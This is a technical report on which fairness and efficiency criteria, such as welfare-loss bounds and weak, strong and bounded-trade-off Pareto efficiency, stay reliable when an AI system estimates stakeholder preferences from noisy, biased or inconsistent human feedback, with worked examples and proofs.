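# Which fairness and efficiency criteria survive noisy estimates of stakeholder preferences

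## How preference estimates go wrong, and what it means for a criterion to survive

Welfare economics and social choice theory study how a group should choose when its members want different things. They offer many criteria for a good compromise, such as efficiency, which means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, or priority for whoever is worst off. Economists mostly stated these criteria for a planner who knows what everyone wants. An AI system that serves many people has to estimate their preferences from ratings and choices, and each estimate is somewhat wrong. Some criteria still give nearly correct results when the estimates are nearly right, but others can fail badly however small the error.

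### Stakeholders, options and estimates

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose preferences the system should take into account. There are n stakeholders, and the system must pick one option from a set X, which might hold budgets, policies or draft answers. The *true utility* u_i(x) measures how good option x is for stakeholder i, and û_i(x) is the system's estimate of it. The *error bound* δ is the largest gap between the two over all stakeholders and options. The system applies its rule to û, but how good the chosen option actually is depends on u.

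The words "all options" matter in that definition because a small average error offers little protection when maximizing over estimates. Suppose a system searches a thousand options for the highest total utility, and its estimates are nearly perfect for 999 of them but 5 points too high for the last. The search will tend to choose the last one, because maximizing favors the options whose utility is most overestimated.

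This report uses two notions of efficiency. An option is *weakly Pareto optimal* if no other option is strictly better for every stakeholder. It is *strongly Pareto optimal* if no other option is at least as good for every stakeholder and strictly better for at least one.

| Option | Utility for stakeholder 1 | Utility for stakeholder 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
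| D | 4 | 4 |

D fails both tests because A is better for both stakeholders. B and C pass both. A passes only the weak test, since no option in the table is better for both stakeholders, but B is better for stakeholder 2 and equally good for stakeholder 1. This result depends on stakeholder 1 valuing A and B at exactly 5. If A's value were estimated at 5.01, A would appear to pass both tests.

### Where the errors come from

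Much of the preference data behind AI systems consists of comparisons in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Such choices are usually described with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys from a statistician's point of view. In this model, the probability that someone picks x over y is σ(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the utility of an answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and if x's utility is higher by 2, it is 88%. The system then looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

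The most benign source of error is having too few answers, because this error shrinks as data come in, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. Ten answers from someone who prefers x 60% of the time will show a majority for y about one time in six. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a training experiment with this kind of random variation in the labels, in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs still appeared, slightly less cleanly, though the paper's theory predicts it only at larger numbers of comparisons.

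Inconsistent answers are harder to deal with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same annotator. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

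In the PluriHarms data these swings lean one way, so they don't average out as random scatter around a stable opinion would. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and dropping the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. û therefore depends heavily on which inconsistent annotators one keeps. This doesn't show that the consistent annotators are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

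On some questions, people may have no stable preference at all, in which case there is no u for û to approximate and δ has no meaning. Researchers can get some evidence of this by asking the same question repeatedly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two small studies, with 30 and 82 participants, on which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Some scenarios were repeated in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) scaled the design up to 1,410 participants and repeated six scenarios both within each session and across sessions. A reversal within one session looks like noise, but a reversal between sessions might be a change of mind, which would make the older estimate outdated rather than imprecise. The formal results below all assume that a true u exists and does not change, which is a strong assumption for some moral questions.

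Systematic bias is the source of error that more data cannot remove. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses people who compare answers with limited attention and partly fall back on a habitual default, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. If the default amounts to a consistent scoring of the options, the Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting choices perfectly, and the default becomes part of the fitted utility. Suppose careful judgment would put x ahead of y by 0.3, while habit favours y by 0.5. The fitted utilities then put y ahead by 0.2, however many answers are collected. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, adds fatigue, context and strategic answering as reasons why behaviour can differ from preference. In its example, a smart pantry records that someone eats Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the person wants them.

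Small errors in choice frequencies can also become large errors in utilities. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which people prefer x to z 99% of the time and z to y 2% of the time. Two training runs learn the first figure as 99.99% and 98.01%, about 1% off in either direction. For x and y, a pair absent from the training data, the Bradley–Terry formula then gives a probability of 0.995 in one model and 0.50 in the other. (The paper prints 0.96 for the higher figure, apparently a slip; the correct value makes its point stronger.) The utility gap between x and z is 9.2 in one model and 3.9 in the other. So when a preference is close to unanimous, a tiny error in the observed frequency can mean a very large δ.

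### What comparisons leave open: shift and scale

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in utility. Adding 100 to all of one stakeholder's utilities leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons determine a stakeholder's utilities only up to an added constant.

Choices also fail to identify the scale of each person's utility, because people differ in how consistently they choose. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a consistency parameter β_i, so that the probability of picking x over y is σ(β_i[u_i(x) − u_i(y)]). Choices then reveal only the product of β_i and u_i, not either factor separately. Suppose Ana has a utility gap of 2 between x and y and a consistency of 1, while Ben has a gap of 1 and a consistency of 2. Both pick x 88% of the time, so no number of comparisons will show that Ana has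 twice as much at stake.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a person's utility as a weighted mix of several reward scores. Choices reveal only each weight divided by a "temperature" that represents randomness. Requiring the weights to sum to one separates the weights from the temperature. This is a reasonable convention, but two people with the same normalized scale need not care equally.

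Other kinds of data don't obviously help. *PEBS* (2026) is based on the observation that some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some have a different baseline. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from signals such as response time, on the theory that people decide faster when they care more. But people also differ in their general speed, so the method compares response times only within a homogeneous group, such as the answers of a single annotator. It can improve estimates of one person's utilities without showing how they compare with someone else's.

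How much these errors matter depends on the criterion. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial for engineers who automate the allocation of things like grid capacity and bus services. It classifies welfare functions, which turn a list of stakeholders' utilities into one number to be maximized, by which changes to the utilities leave the ranking of options the same. A sum of utilities gives the same ranking if a different constant is added to each stakeholder's utilities, but it needs a common scale. The Nash rule, which multiplies stakeholders' gains over some benchmark, allows both the constants and the scales to differ. A rule that favours the worst-off stakeholder has to compare utility levels across people, so data on how each stakeholder compares the options cannot support it alone. The two Pareto criteria need the least information, since they use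 only each stakeholder's own ordering of the options.

Hall and colleagues consider a proxy for the true costs to each person. The proxy is good enough when it ranks options as the true costs would, which holds whenever it differs from the true costs only by a transformation that the rule ignores. An error can therefore be numerically huge but harmless. It also follows that δ has meaning only after someone has chosen a zero and a unit for each stakeholder. We assume from here on that these have been chosen.

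### Three senses of surviving

"This criterion survives small errors" can mean at least three things, and a criterion may survive in one sense and fail in another.

A criterion can survive in the sense that whatever passes it under the estimated preferences nearly passes it under the true ones. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Small changes to the payoffs can create or remove exact equilibria, so an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may not be one in the true game. But if every estimated payoff is within δ of the truth, then at a true equilibrium no player can gain more than 2δ by deviating in the estimated game, because a gain is the difference of two payoffs and each can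 be off by δ. By the same reasoning, if no player can gain more than 2δ by deviating in the estimated game, none can gain more than 4δ in the true one. Accepting every set of strategies that meets the 2δ limit in the estimated game therefore includes all the true equilibria, and anything else it includes is close to an equilibrium. The argument works for any criterion that requires a score to be within some tolerance of its target, provided the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the payoff error.

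A criterion can also survive in the sense that the chosen outcome moves little. Suppose two stakeholders share one unit of budget, and the system maximizes the sum of their utilities. If each stakeholder's utility is the square root of their share, the best split is half and half. Overestimating the first stakeholder's utility by 1% moves their share only from 0.500 to 0.505. With linear utilities, an error of similar size can reverse the outcome under the same rule. If the first stakeholder gets 1.00 per unit of budget and the second gets 1.01, the best choice is to give everything to the second. If the first is instead estimated at 1.02, the system gives everything to the first.

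Still, the swing lowers total utility by only 0.01. In the remaining sense of survival, the choice may change sharply, but the *welfare loss*, meaning the true welfare given up by choosing with estimated instead of true preferences, is small.

Two continuity properties describe how the set of options that pass a criterion behaves as estimates improve. A criterion is *upper semicontinuous* if, whenever options that pass under increasingly accurate estimates converge, their limit passes under the true preferences. This rules out false passes that persist in the limit. A criterion is *lower semicontinuous* if, for every option that passes under the true preferences, some option close to it passes whenever the estimates are accurate enough.

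When two options tie for the highest total utility, any increase in one's total, however small, stops the other from being a maximizer, so lower semicontinuity fails. Upper semicontinuity holds because an option that beats every rival under each of a series of estimates at least ties with every rival in the limit. Weak Pareto optimality is also upper semicontinuous. *On the existence and the stability of solutions in nonconvex vector optimization* (2025) proves this for a class of problems in which small linear terms disturb each objective. Liu et al. (2021), in *Solvability of a Regular Polynomial Vector Optimization Problem without Convexity*, prove a more intuitive version. For any margin around the set of options that pass under the true preferences, however thin, all options that pass under sufficiently good estimates lie within that margin.

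However, "sufficiently good" might mean very good. Semicontinuity is a property of limits, so it doesn't determine how much a system loses at its actual δ.

### A bound on the welfare loss

For many welfare functions there is a simple answer. Let W be a welfare function that changes by at most L times the largest change in any stakeholder's utility. (Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous, with constant L.) Let x* be the option that maximizes W under the true utilities, and x̂ the one that maximizes it under the estimates. Then

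W(u(x*)) ≤ W(û(x*)) + Lδ ≤ W(û(x̂)) + Lδ ≤ W(u(x̂)) + 2Lδ.

The first step replaces true utilities with estimates at x*, which changes W by at most Lδ. The second holds because x̂ is the best option under the estimates. The third replaces estimates with true utilities at x̂, which changes W by at most another Lδ. So **choosing with estimates loses at most 2Lδ of true welfare.** Cousins and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, that the loss is at most 2Lδ + α if the chosen option is within α of the best under the estimates.

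The 2δ bound holds regardless of the number of options, the shape of the option set or the source of the errors. It covers bias as well as noise, provided δ is large enough to include the bias. No factor smaller than 2 works in general. Suppose a single stakeholder has true utilities of 0.10 and 0 for two options, and δ = 0.05. Both estimates can be 0.05, and a system that breaks the tie in favor of the worse option loses 0.10, which is exactly 2δ.

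L depends on the criterion. It is 1 for the average utility and for the utility of the worst-off stakeholder, since the minimum of a list cannot change by more than the entry that changes most. For the sum over n stakeholders, L is n, which gives the same guarantee as the average in different units. With ten stakeholders and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.0 in total, or 0.1 per stakeholder. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) works out the constants for some families between the average and the minimum. The Kolm family, a smooth blend of the two, has L = 1. Gini welfare functions, which give more weight to worse-off stakeholders, have L equal to the sum of the weights.

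Power means can be more sensitive to errors in the estimates. They include the geometric mean, which is the Nash rule in another form. Pardeshi and colleagues bound L for the whole family by the highest possible utility divided by the lowest. If utilities run from 0.1 to 10, that allows L = 100, and with δ = 0.05 the loss is guaranteed to be at most 10. Welfare can't vary by more than 9.9 anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If utilities can reach zero, the geometric mean has no finite L. For example, changing the pair (0, 100) to (0.01, 100) raises it from 0 to 1. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) shows that, as a result, estimating a weighted Nash welfare to a fixed accuracy can take arbitrarily many samples. The geometric mean is still continuous, so the loss goes to zero as the estimates improve, but not necessarily in proportion to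 δ.

Continuity is therefore useful even on its own, and Hall and colleagues make it one of their axioms. It requires that if society ranks x at least as high as y under every cost profile in a sequence converging to the true one, it also ranks them that way under the true profile. They note that when two options are nearly tied, noisy measurements can make the system switch between them, and a control system that measures and decides repeatedly may keep switching. Continuity does not prevent this, but it confines the switching to options that are almost equally good.

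If a rule has a jump in it, a small estimation error can cause a large loss. Suppose a system maximizes the sum of two stakeholders' utilities, plus a bonus of 10 when both get at least 5. One option gives them (6, 6) and scores 22. Another gives them (4.99, 9) and truly scores 13.99, but if the 4.99 is estimated as 5.00, its score rises to 24. The system then picks the second option and loses about 8 points of true score because of an error of 0.01. Better measurement doesn't remove the problem, since an error of 0.0001 would cause about the same loss if the true value were 4.9999.

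However, outcomes that are almost equally good by the welfare function may not seem so to the stakeholders. With linear utilities in the budget example, an error of 0.02 moves the whole budget from the second stakeholder to the first, even though the sum of utilities falls by just 0.01, well within the bound.

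## Weak and strong Pareto efficiency under small errors

The two Pareto criteria depend only on how each stakeholder ranks the options, so only errors that change a ranking can affect them. Weak Pareto optimality is fairly robust to such errors, but strong Pareto optimality is not. Even under nearly perfect estimates, an option can appear strongly Pareto optimal when another option would make someone much better off and no one worse off.

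### What the weak test guarantees

Call an option *ε-weakly Pareto optimal* if no other option is better for every stakeholder by more than ε. Then **an option that is weakly Pareto optimal under the estimates is 2δ-weakly Pareto optimal under the truth.**

To prove this, let x pass the weak test under the estimates, and suppose that some option y is truly better for every stakeholder by more than 2δ. Then for every stakeholder i,

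û_i(y) ≥ u_i(y) − δ > u_i(x) + δ ≥ û_i(x).

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the supposition. So y looks strictly better than x for everyone, and x cannot have passed the test.

For example, with δ = 0.01, no alternative gives every stakeholder more than 0.02 extra. As with the bound on welfare loss, the factor of 2 can't be reduced, because errors of 0.01 can make a true gap of 0.02 look like a tie.

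The proof treats each stakeholder separately, so the error bounds can differ. If δ_i is the bound for stakeholder i, no option is better than the chosen one by more than 2δ_i for every i. Changing the unit of Ana's utility multiplies her gains and her error bound by the same factor, so this version of the guarantee doesn't require comparing her units with Ben's.

Libura and Nikulin (2005), in *Stability and accuracy functions in multicriteria linear combinatorial optimization problems*, derive a similar result for problems such as route planning, where the cost of an option is the sum of the estimated costs of its parts. They measure an option's shortfall as the percentage by which its cost exceeds that of some alternative on every criterion at once. In their example, three round trips through four cities cost (9, 9), (7, 10) and (6, 11) on two criteria, so all three are efficient. Each has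 an advantage of 1 over its closest rival. Any two trips differ in four road segments, so errors of 0.25 per segment can just cancel that advantage. With errors of 0.5 per segment, the worst-case shortfalls are 12.5%, 11% and 20%, respectively. The shortfall grows continuously from zero as the errors grow.

However, weak Pareto optimality is easy to satisfy, which limits the value of the guarantee. Any one stakeholder's favorite option passes, no matter how bad it is for the others. If one stakeholder is indifferent among all the options, every option passes. So in a group of a thousand, the 2δ guarantee can hold even when another option would greatly help 999 stakeholders.

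### An error of 0.01 can hide a full unit

Strong Pareto optimality rules out such waste, at least when the utilities are known exactly. An option fails the strong test when another option *dominates* it, meaning that the other is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. Consider two options:

| Option | True utilities | Estimated utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) |
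| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

B dominates A under the true preferences, since it gives the second stakeholder a full unit more without making the first worse off. But under the estimates, moving from A to B seems to leave the first stakeholder 0.01 worse off, so A passes the test for strong Pareto efficiency. This can happen however small the error is, and the second stakeholder still loses a full unit under A, so no constant times δ can bound the loss.

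The 2δ guarantee still holds for A, but it doesn't limit the second stakeholder's loss, because B doesn't make the first stakeholder any better off. Libura and Nikulin's measure has the same limitation. They point out that it can be zero for an option that is not strongly efficient.

Whether the system picks A depends on how it chooses among the options that pass. If it maximizes total utility, it picks B, because B's estimated total is 2 and A's is 1.01. The risk arises when the system filters options with the strong test and then applies another rule, such as letting the first stakeholder choose from what remains.

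B passes the strong test for any δ below 0.5 because the second stakeholder's preference for it is so large. Korotkov (2015), in *Stability Analysis in Multicriteria Discrete Portfolio Optimization*, lists five kinds of stability for sets of efficient options. The A-and-B menu has one of the less demanding kinds, in which at least one efficient option stays efficient under every sufficiently small error. The strong test therefore keeps B but doesn't remove A, the worse option.

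### More indifferent stakeholders make it worse

Suppose k stakeholders are exactly indifferent between A and B, and all the others (at least one) clearly prefer B. If the estimates have independent, symmetric, continuous errors too small to reverse the clear preferences, each indifferent stakeholder is equally likely to appear to prefer A or B. B appears to dominate A only if all k appear to prefer B, which happens with probability 2^(−k). A therefore appears undominated with probability 1 − 2^(−k), which is 0.5 for one indifferent stakeholder, 0.97 for five and above 0.999 for ten.

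This formula does not include the size of the noise, so the probability stays the same even when collecting more answers shrinks the noise. A random error is equally likely to fall on either side of zero, however small it is.

Having more options that dominate A doesn't make its inefficiency much easier to detect either. If ten options truly dominate A, and the same ten stakeholders are indifferent between A and each of them, the chance that at least one option still appears to dominate A is at most 10/1024, or about 1%.

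The independence assumption matters more. If all the errors had the same sign, A would look undominated half the time, whatever k is. A shared bias, such as a habit of favoring familiar formats, could push the probability that A looks undominated to 0 or 1, depending on which option has the familiar format. But with independent errors, the strong test rules out fewer options as the group grows, because large groups usually contain many people with no stake in a given choice. In such groups, almost any option will look undominated.

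### Why true optima survive but false ones get in

Tanino (1986), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis in Convex Vector Optimization*, studied how the set of strongly efficient outcomes changes when a parameter of the problem changes. An outcome here is a list of utilities, not the option that produces it. Tanino minimizes costs, but the results carry over to maximizing utilities. The theorems assume that the set of available option-parameter pairs is convex, that utilities are concave in the option and parameter together, and that at least one option remains available after any small change in the parameter.

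Under these assumptions, the strongly efficient set is upper semicontinuous if the set of possible outcomes is upper semicontinuous and the strongly and weakly efficient sets coincide under the true parameter. The strongly efficient set is lower semicontinuous, even if the two sets differ, when the sets of available options are closed and some strongly efficient outcome comes from only a bounded set of options.

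Errors can put bumps in an estimated utility function, so it may not be concave even when the true function is smooth and concave. But Tanino also restates results from Tanino and Sawaragi (1980) that don't require convexity. For upper semicontinuity, these require the set of outcomes to vary continuously and the weakly and strongly efficient sets to coincide. For lower semicontinuity, they require the set of outcomes to vary continuously within a bounded region, and every outcome to be either strongly efficient or dominated by one that is. If X is closed and bounded, and the true and estimated utilities are continuous, every condition holds automatically except that the two efficient sets coincide, because an error of at most δ moves each utility in an outcome by at most δ.

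If an option x is strongly efficient under the true preferences, then under accurate enough estimates, either x or an option with nearly the same utilities is strongly efficient. To see why, consider a sequence of estimates whose errors shrink to zero. Whenever x is not strongly efficient under one of these estimates, another option is, and it appears at least as good as x for everyone. Any limit of these other options' utilities must give everyone at least as much true utility as x does. Since nothing dominates x, that limit must equal x's own utilities.

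Suppose options that pass the strong test converge to a limit as the estimation error shrinks to zero. They also pass the weak test, so by the 2δ guarantee the limit is weakly efficient under the true preferences. If weak and strong efficiency coincide, the limit is also strongly efficient. Otherwise, it may be an option like A, which B dominates without being strictly better for everyone.

Kon (2009), in *Stability in Multicriteria Location Problems*, applies this kind of analysis to a company that designs a product for customers whose ideal products it can only estimate. Each product is a point in a space of characteristics, and customers prefer products closer to their ideal. Under mild conditions, the weakly efficient set is upper semicontinuous in the estimated ideals and the strongly efficient set is lower semicontinuous. Where the two sets coincide, they have both properties.

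Kon also distinguishes products from outcomes. Suppose two different products give every customer exactly the same utility and no product dominates either. A tiny error can make one dominate the other, so a strongly efficient product can drop out of the efficient set without a similar product taking its place. Customers lose nothing, since the remaining product is just as good for them.

### The weakly efficient set can lose members

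The weak test is upper semicontinuous even where weak and strong efficiency differ. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis in Convex Vector Optimization* (Kuk, Tanino and Tanaka, 1995) proves this for convex problems. But a small error can still make a weakly efficient option fail the test. In the example above, A is weakly efficient because the first stakeholder doesn't gain from B. If the error instead raises that stakeholder's estimated utility for B to 1.01, B looks better for both stakeholders and A fails.

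With a continuous range of options, a small error can remove nearly every option from the weakly efficient set. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and suppose the first stakeholder is indifferent among them while the second prefers higher numbers. Every option is weakly efficient. If the estimates give the first stakeholder a slight preference for higher numbers, say a utility of 0.01t for option t, only t = 1 remains weakly efficient.

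*On the existence and the stability of solutions in nonsmooth vector optimization* (Tran, Le and Nguyen, 2025) gives an example of this kind with an unbounded range of options, where the whole line is weakly efficient but an arbitrarily slight tilt leaves no weakly efficient option. A tilt on an unbounded range produces unbounded errors, so no finite δ covers this case. The paper also gives a more stable example, in which the options are all numbers x ≥ −1 and the two costs are x and x². The weakly efficient set runs from −1 to 0, and replacing the second cost with x² − 0.02x extends it only to 0.01.

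These losses do little harm. Every true weak optimum is 2δ-weakly Pareto optimal under the estimates, by the earlier proof with u and û swapped, so any that fails the exact test fails by at most 2δ. Emelichev and Platonov (2006), in *About One Discrete Analog of Hausdorff Semi-Continuity of Suitable Mapping*, study finite menus of options whose costs are sums of uncertain weights. They show that the weakly efficient set keeps all its members under small enough errors exactly when, for every member and every rival option, the member is better for someone. So an option can drop out under arbitrarily small errors only if some rival is at least as good for everybody. With a single criterion, this reduces to the familiar fact that an optimum is stable only if it is unique.

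### When the two notions coincide

Weak and strong Pareto optimality coincide if the options form a convex set and every stakeholder's utility is continuous and strictly concave. *Strictly concave* means that a mixture of two different options is worth more than the corresponding average of their utilities. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) states this result in terms of costs. The proof is that if y dominates x, then for every stakeholder i the option halfway between them is worth strictly more than the average of u_i(x) and u_i(y), which is at least u_i(x). Everyone therefore strictly prefers the midpoint to x, so x is not weakly Pareto optimal either.

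This might describe people dividing a budget who gain less from each extra dollar spent, whatever the item. But it excludes anyone who is indifferent between options, because a constant utility isn't strictly concave. Lotteries make the set of options convex, but they don't meet the condition either, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. In the A-and-B example, a lottery that gives B with probability p is worth (1, p), so the first stakeholder is indifferent among all the lotteries.

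Kon's product problem shows that convexity of the option set is not enough. Suppose a customer judges a product only by the characteristic furthest from their ideal. If the ideal is (0, 0), then (1, −1), (1, 1) and every product on the line between them are equally good. Another customer might have (1, 1) as their ideal and care a great deal which of these the company makes.

Even when the two notions coincide, convergence can be slow. Let the options be the numbers t from −1 to 1, with u₁(t) = 1 − t² and u₂(t) = t. Under both notions, the efficient options are those from 0 to 1. Suppose δ = 0.01, and the estimate of u₁ is 0.01 too high at t = −0.14 but 0.01 too low almost everywhere else. Then −0.14 looks like the first stakeholder's favorite and passes the strong test, but t = 0.14 is actually just as good for the first stakeholder and gives the second 0.28 more. With δ = 0.0001, a similar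 error can hide a gain of 0.028, so making the estimates a hundred times more accurate reduces the hidden gain only tenfold.

The two notions also coincide when benefits are freely transferable, and the bound is better. Suppose stakeholders can transfer any amount of benefit to one another, one for one. If B gives the second stakeholder an extra unit, that stakeholder can give 0.1 to the first, producing the outcome (1.1, 0.9), which is strictly better than A for both. A now fails even if its estimate is (1.01, 0). In general, if some alternative would raise the total utility of n stakeholders by g, transfers could give each of them g/n. The 2δ guarantee then implies g/n ≤ 2δ, so the hidden gain is at most 2nδ, or 0.2 with ten stakeholders and δ = 0.01. The system must include these transfers among its options and estimate their utilities to within δ. Such transfers are often possible with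 money, but usually not when the choice is between two draft answers to a question.

### Finite menus

A finite menu of policies or answers often has neither of these features, because there is no midpoint between two answers and no way to pass on part of the benefit of one. *Conditions of Stability, Pseudo-Stability and Quasi-Stability of the Pareto Set* (Emelichev and Podkopaev, 1998) gives exact conditions for stability in finite problems where costs are sums of uncertain weights, or continuous increasing functions of such sums. Small enough errors add no option to the strongly efficient set if and only if that set equals the weakly efficient set. They remove no option from it if and only if, whenever a member is compared with any other option, the member is better for at least one person, so no member can have an exact duplicate.

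When the first condition holds, a finite menu, unlike a continuous one, guarantees a single margin m > 0 such that every option that truly fails has a rival better for everyone by at least m. If δ is below m/2, none of the failing options can pass. But the condition breaks if even one option is like A, which passes the weak test only because someone is indifferent, and then no positive δ is small enough to guarantee that every failing option is rejected.

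### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

One might object that people almost never value two options exactly equally. If B is even slightly better than A for everyone, then A fails both the weak and strong tests, and accurate enough estimates will exclude it.

This is true in the limit, but the estimates may never get that accurate. Suppose B is truly better than A by a small gap g for each of k stakeholders, and much better for one more. Let s be the standard deviation of the error in each person's estimated gap, and assume the errors are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the probability that A looks undominated.

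| g divided by s | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (exact tie) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

When the gap is a fifth of the typical error, the results are almost the same as for an exact tie. Even when the gap equals the typical error, A usually passes with ten stakeholders. Unlike with exact ties, more data helps here, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so moving from the second row to the last requires 225 times as many.

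Near-ties in this sense are probably common. When ratings are as inconsistent as those in PRISM, a true difference of 3 points out of 100 is close to a tie. Exact ties can also occur, for example when residents of one district do not care which bus route another district gets.

The problem remains even with perfect estimates. If A is truly worth (1.0001, 0) and B is worth (1, 1), A is strongly Pareto optimal, because the first stakeholder would lose 0.0001 by moving to B. Under the strong test, that loss blocks the second stakeholder's gain of 1, which is why the usual repairs limit how large a gain a tiny loss can block.

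## Approximate efficiency and limits on trade-offs

Optimization theorists relax Pareto efficiency because their algorithms usually stop slightly short of an exact optimum. With one objective, the obvious relaxation is to accept anything within ε of the best value. With several stakeholders, many relaxations are possible, and White's *Epsilon efficiency* (1986) examines six. They differ in whose gains must be large and whether anyone may lose. Three versions matter most for a system that works from estimates.

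| Test | A rival rules out an option if it gives |
| --- | --- |
| ε-weak test | every stakeholder more than ε extra |
| No-loss test | some stakeholder more than ε extra, and nobody loses anything |
| Small-loss test | some stakeholder more than ε extra, and nobody loses more than η |

The ε-weak test is the oldest and most common. Gutiérrez, Jiménez and Novo (2006), in *On approximate efficiency in multiobjective programming*, credit a close relative of it to Kutateladze (1979), while Engau and Wiecek (2005), in *Cone characterizations of approximate solutions in real-vector optimization*, credit Loridan (1984) with bringing it into multi-objective programming. The test has the 2δ guarantee but is permissive, because a rival cannot rule out an option if it leaves even one stakeholder no better off. Gutiérrez and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that as ε shrinks to zero, options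 that pass can converge to one far from any strongly efficient option.

### Why ignoring small gains isn't enough

The no-loss test seems to protect individuals better. If the system knew everyone's utilities exactly, no alternative to an option that passed could give any stakeholder a gain of more than ε without making someone else worse off. Helbig (1992) and Tanaka (1995) proposed versions that limit the total gain rather than each person's gain.

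But the no-loss test allows for errors in the wrong place. Option A still survives against option B, as it did under the strong test, because B appears to leave the first stakeholder 0.01 worse off. The error that matters is in the first stakeholder's utility, so raising ε doesn't help until it is as large as the second stakeholder's whole gain.

Even without errors, options that pass can converge to one that fails badly. Suppose one option is worth (1, 1) to two stakeholders, and others are worth (1 + t, −t) for every t from 0 to 1. When t is positive, the option (1 + t, −t) passes because the first stakeholder would lose t by moving to (1, 1). When t = 0, it fails because the same move gives the second stakeholder a full unit and the first loses nothing.

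### Geoffrion's limit on trade-offs

In both examples, a tiny loss to one person blocks a large gain to another. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proposed excluding options where the ratio between the two has no limit. His name for the remaining options was properly efficient; a more descriptive name is *bounded trade-off efficiency*. An option x has it if x is strongly Pareto optimal and there is a number M such that, whenever some option y makes a stakeholder i better off, some stakeholder j loses and

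u_i(y) − u_i(x) ≤ M[u_j(x) − u_j(y)].

So if someone gains g, someone else loses at least g/M.

Geoffrion gives an example of an option that fails. The options are the numbers t ≥ 0, with u₁(t) = t² and u₂(t) = −t³. The option t = 0 is strongly Pareto optimal, since any increase in t lowers u₂. But moving to t = 0.01 raises u₁ by 0.0001 and lowers u₂ by 0.000001, a ratio of 100. At t = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit as t approaches 0, so no M is large enough for every t.

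As it stands, this definition excludes very little. If utilities are continuous and concave and the options form a closed convex set, Geoffrion shows that qualifying outcomes come arbitrarily close to the outcome of every excluded option. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* reports that the definition excludes nothing in linear problems. For an approximate version, *Approximate Proper Efficiency in Vector Optimization via Benson's Approach* (Nguyen, 2023) finds that either no option in a linear problem qualifies or the limit on trade-offs excludes nothing.

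The same problem arises with finite menus. They have only finitely many trade-off ratios, so some M always bounds them all. For example, if one option is worth (1.0001, 0) and another (1, 1), the first qualifies with M = 10,000.

The obvious remedy is to fix M in advance, which is the approach in *On a Practical Notion of Geoffrion Proper Optimality in Multicriteria Optimization* (Shukla, Dutta and colleagues, 2016). *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (Kesarwani, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) argues that decision makers usually want this anyway, since they have some idea of how lopsided a trade-off they will accept.

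Fixing M also makes the test robust. Suppose x passes with bound M under the estimates, and y truly gives stakeholder i a gain g of more than 2δ. The estimated gain is at least g − 2δ, so it is positive, and some stakeholder j must have an estimated loss of at least (g − 2δ)/M. If j's true loss is ℓ, the estimated loss is at most ℓ + 2δ. Therefore

g − 2δ ≤ M(ℓ + 2δ).

If y harms nobody, ℓ is at most zero and g is at most 2(M + 1)δ. For example, with M = 9 and δ = 0.01, a change that harms nobody gives no one a gain of more than 0.2. Option A would fail, because the second stakeholder's gain from B is 100 times the first stakeholder's apparent loss.

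Shukla and colleagues use the same inequality to define approximate solutions, with their tolerance set to 2δ. They prove that if the set of options is closed and utilities are continuous, options that pass with a fixed M and tolerances that shrink to zero can converge only to options that pass exactly. The test with a fixed M is therefore upper semicontinuous.

The result fails if M may differ from option to option, because a tolerance turns a loss of zero into a small positive loss, and some M is always large enough to cover that. On a finite menu, once the tolerance is small enough, the test with a fixed M accepts exactly the options it should, while the test with a free M accepts every weakly Pareto optimal option. A free M still has the other continuity property, at least in convex problems. Kuk, Tanino and Tanaka show that the set of outcomes with bounded trade-offs is lower semicontinuous,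 so after a small change to the problem, each such outcome still has another close to it.

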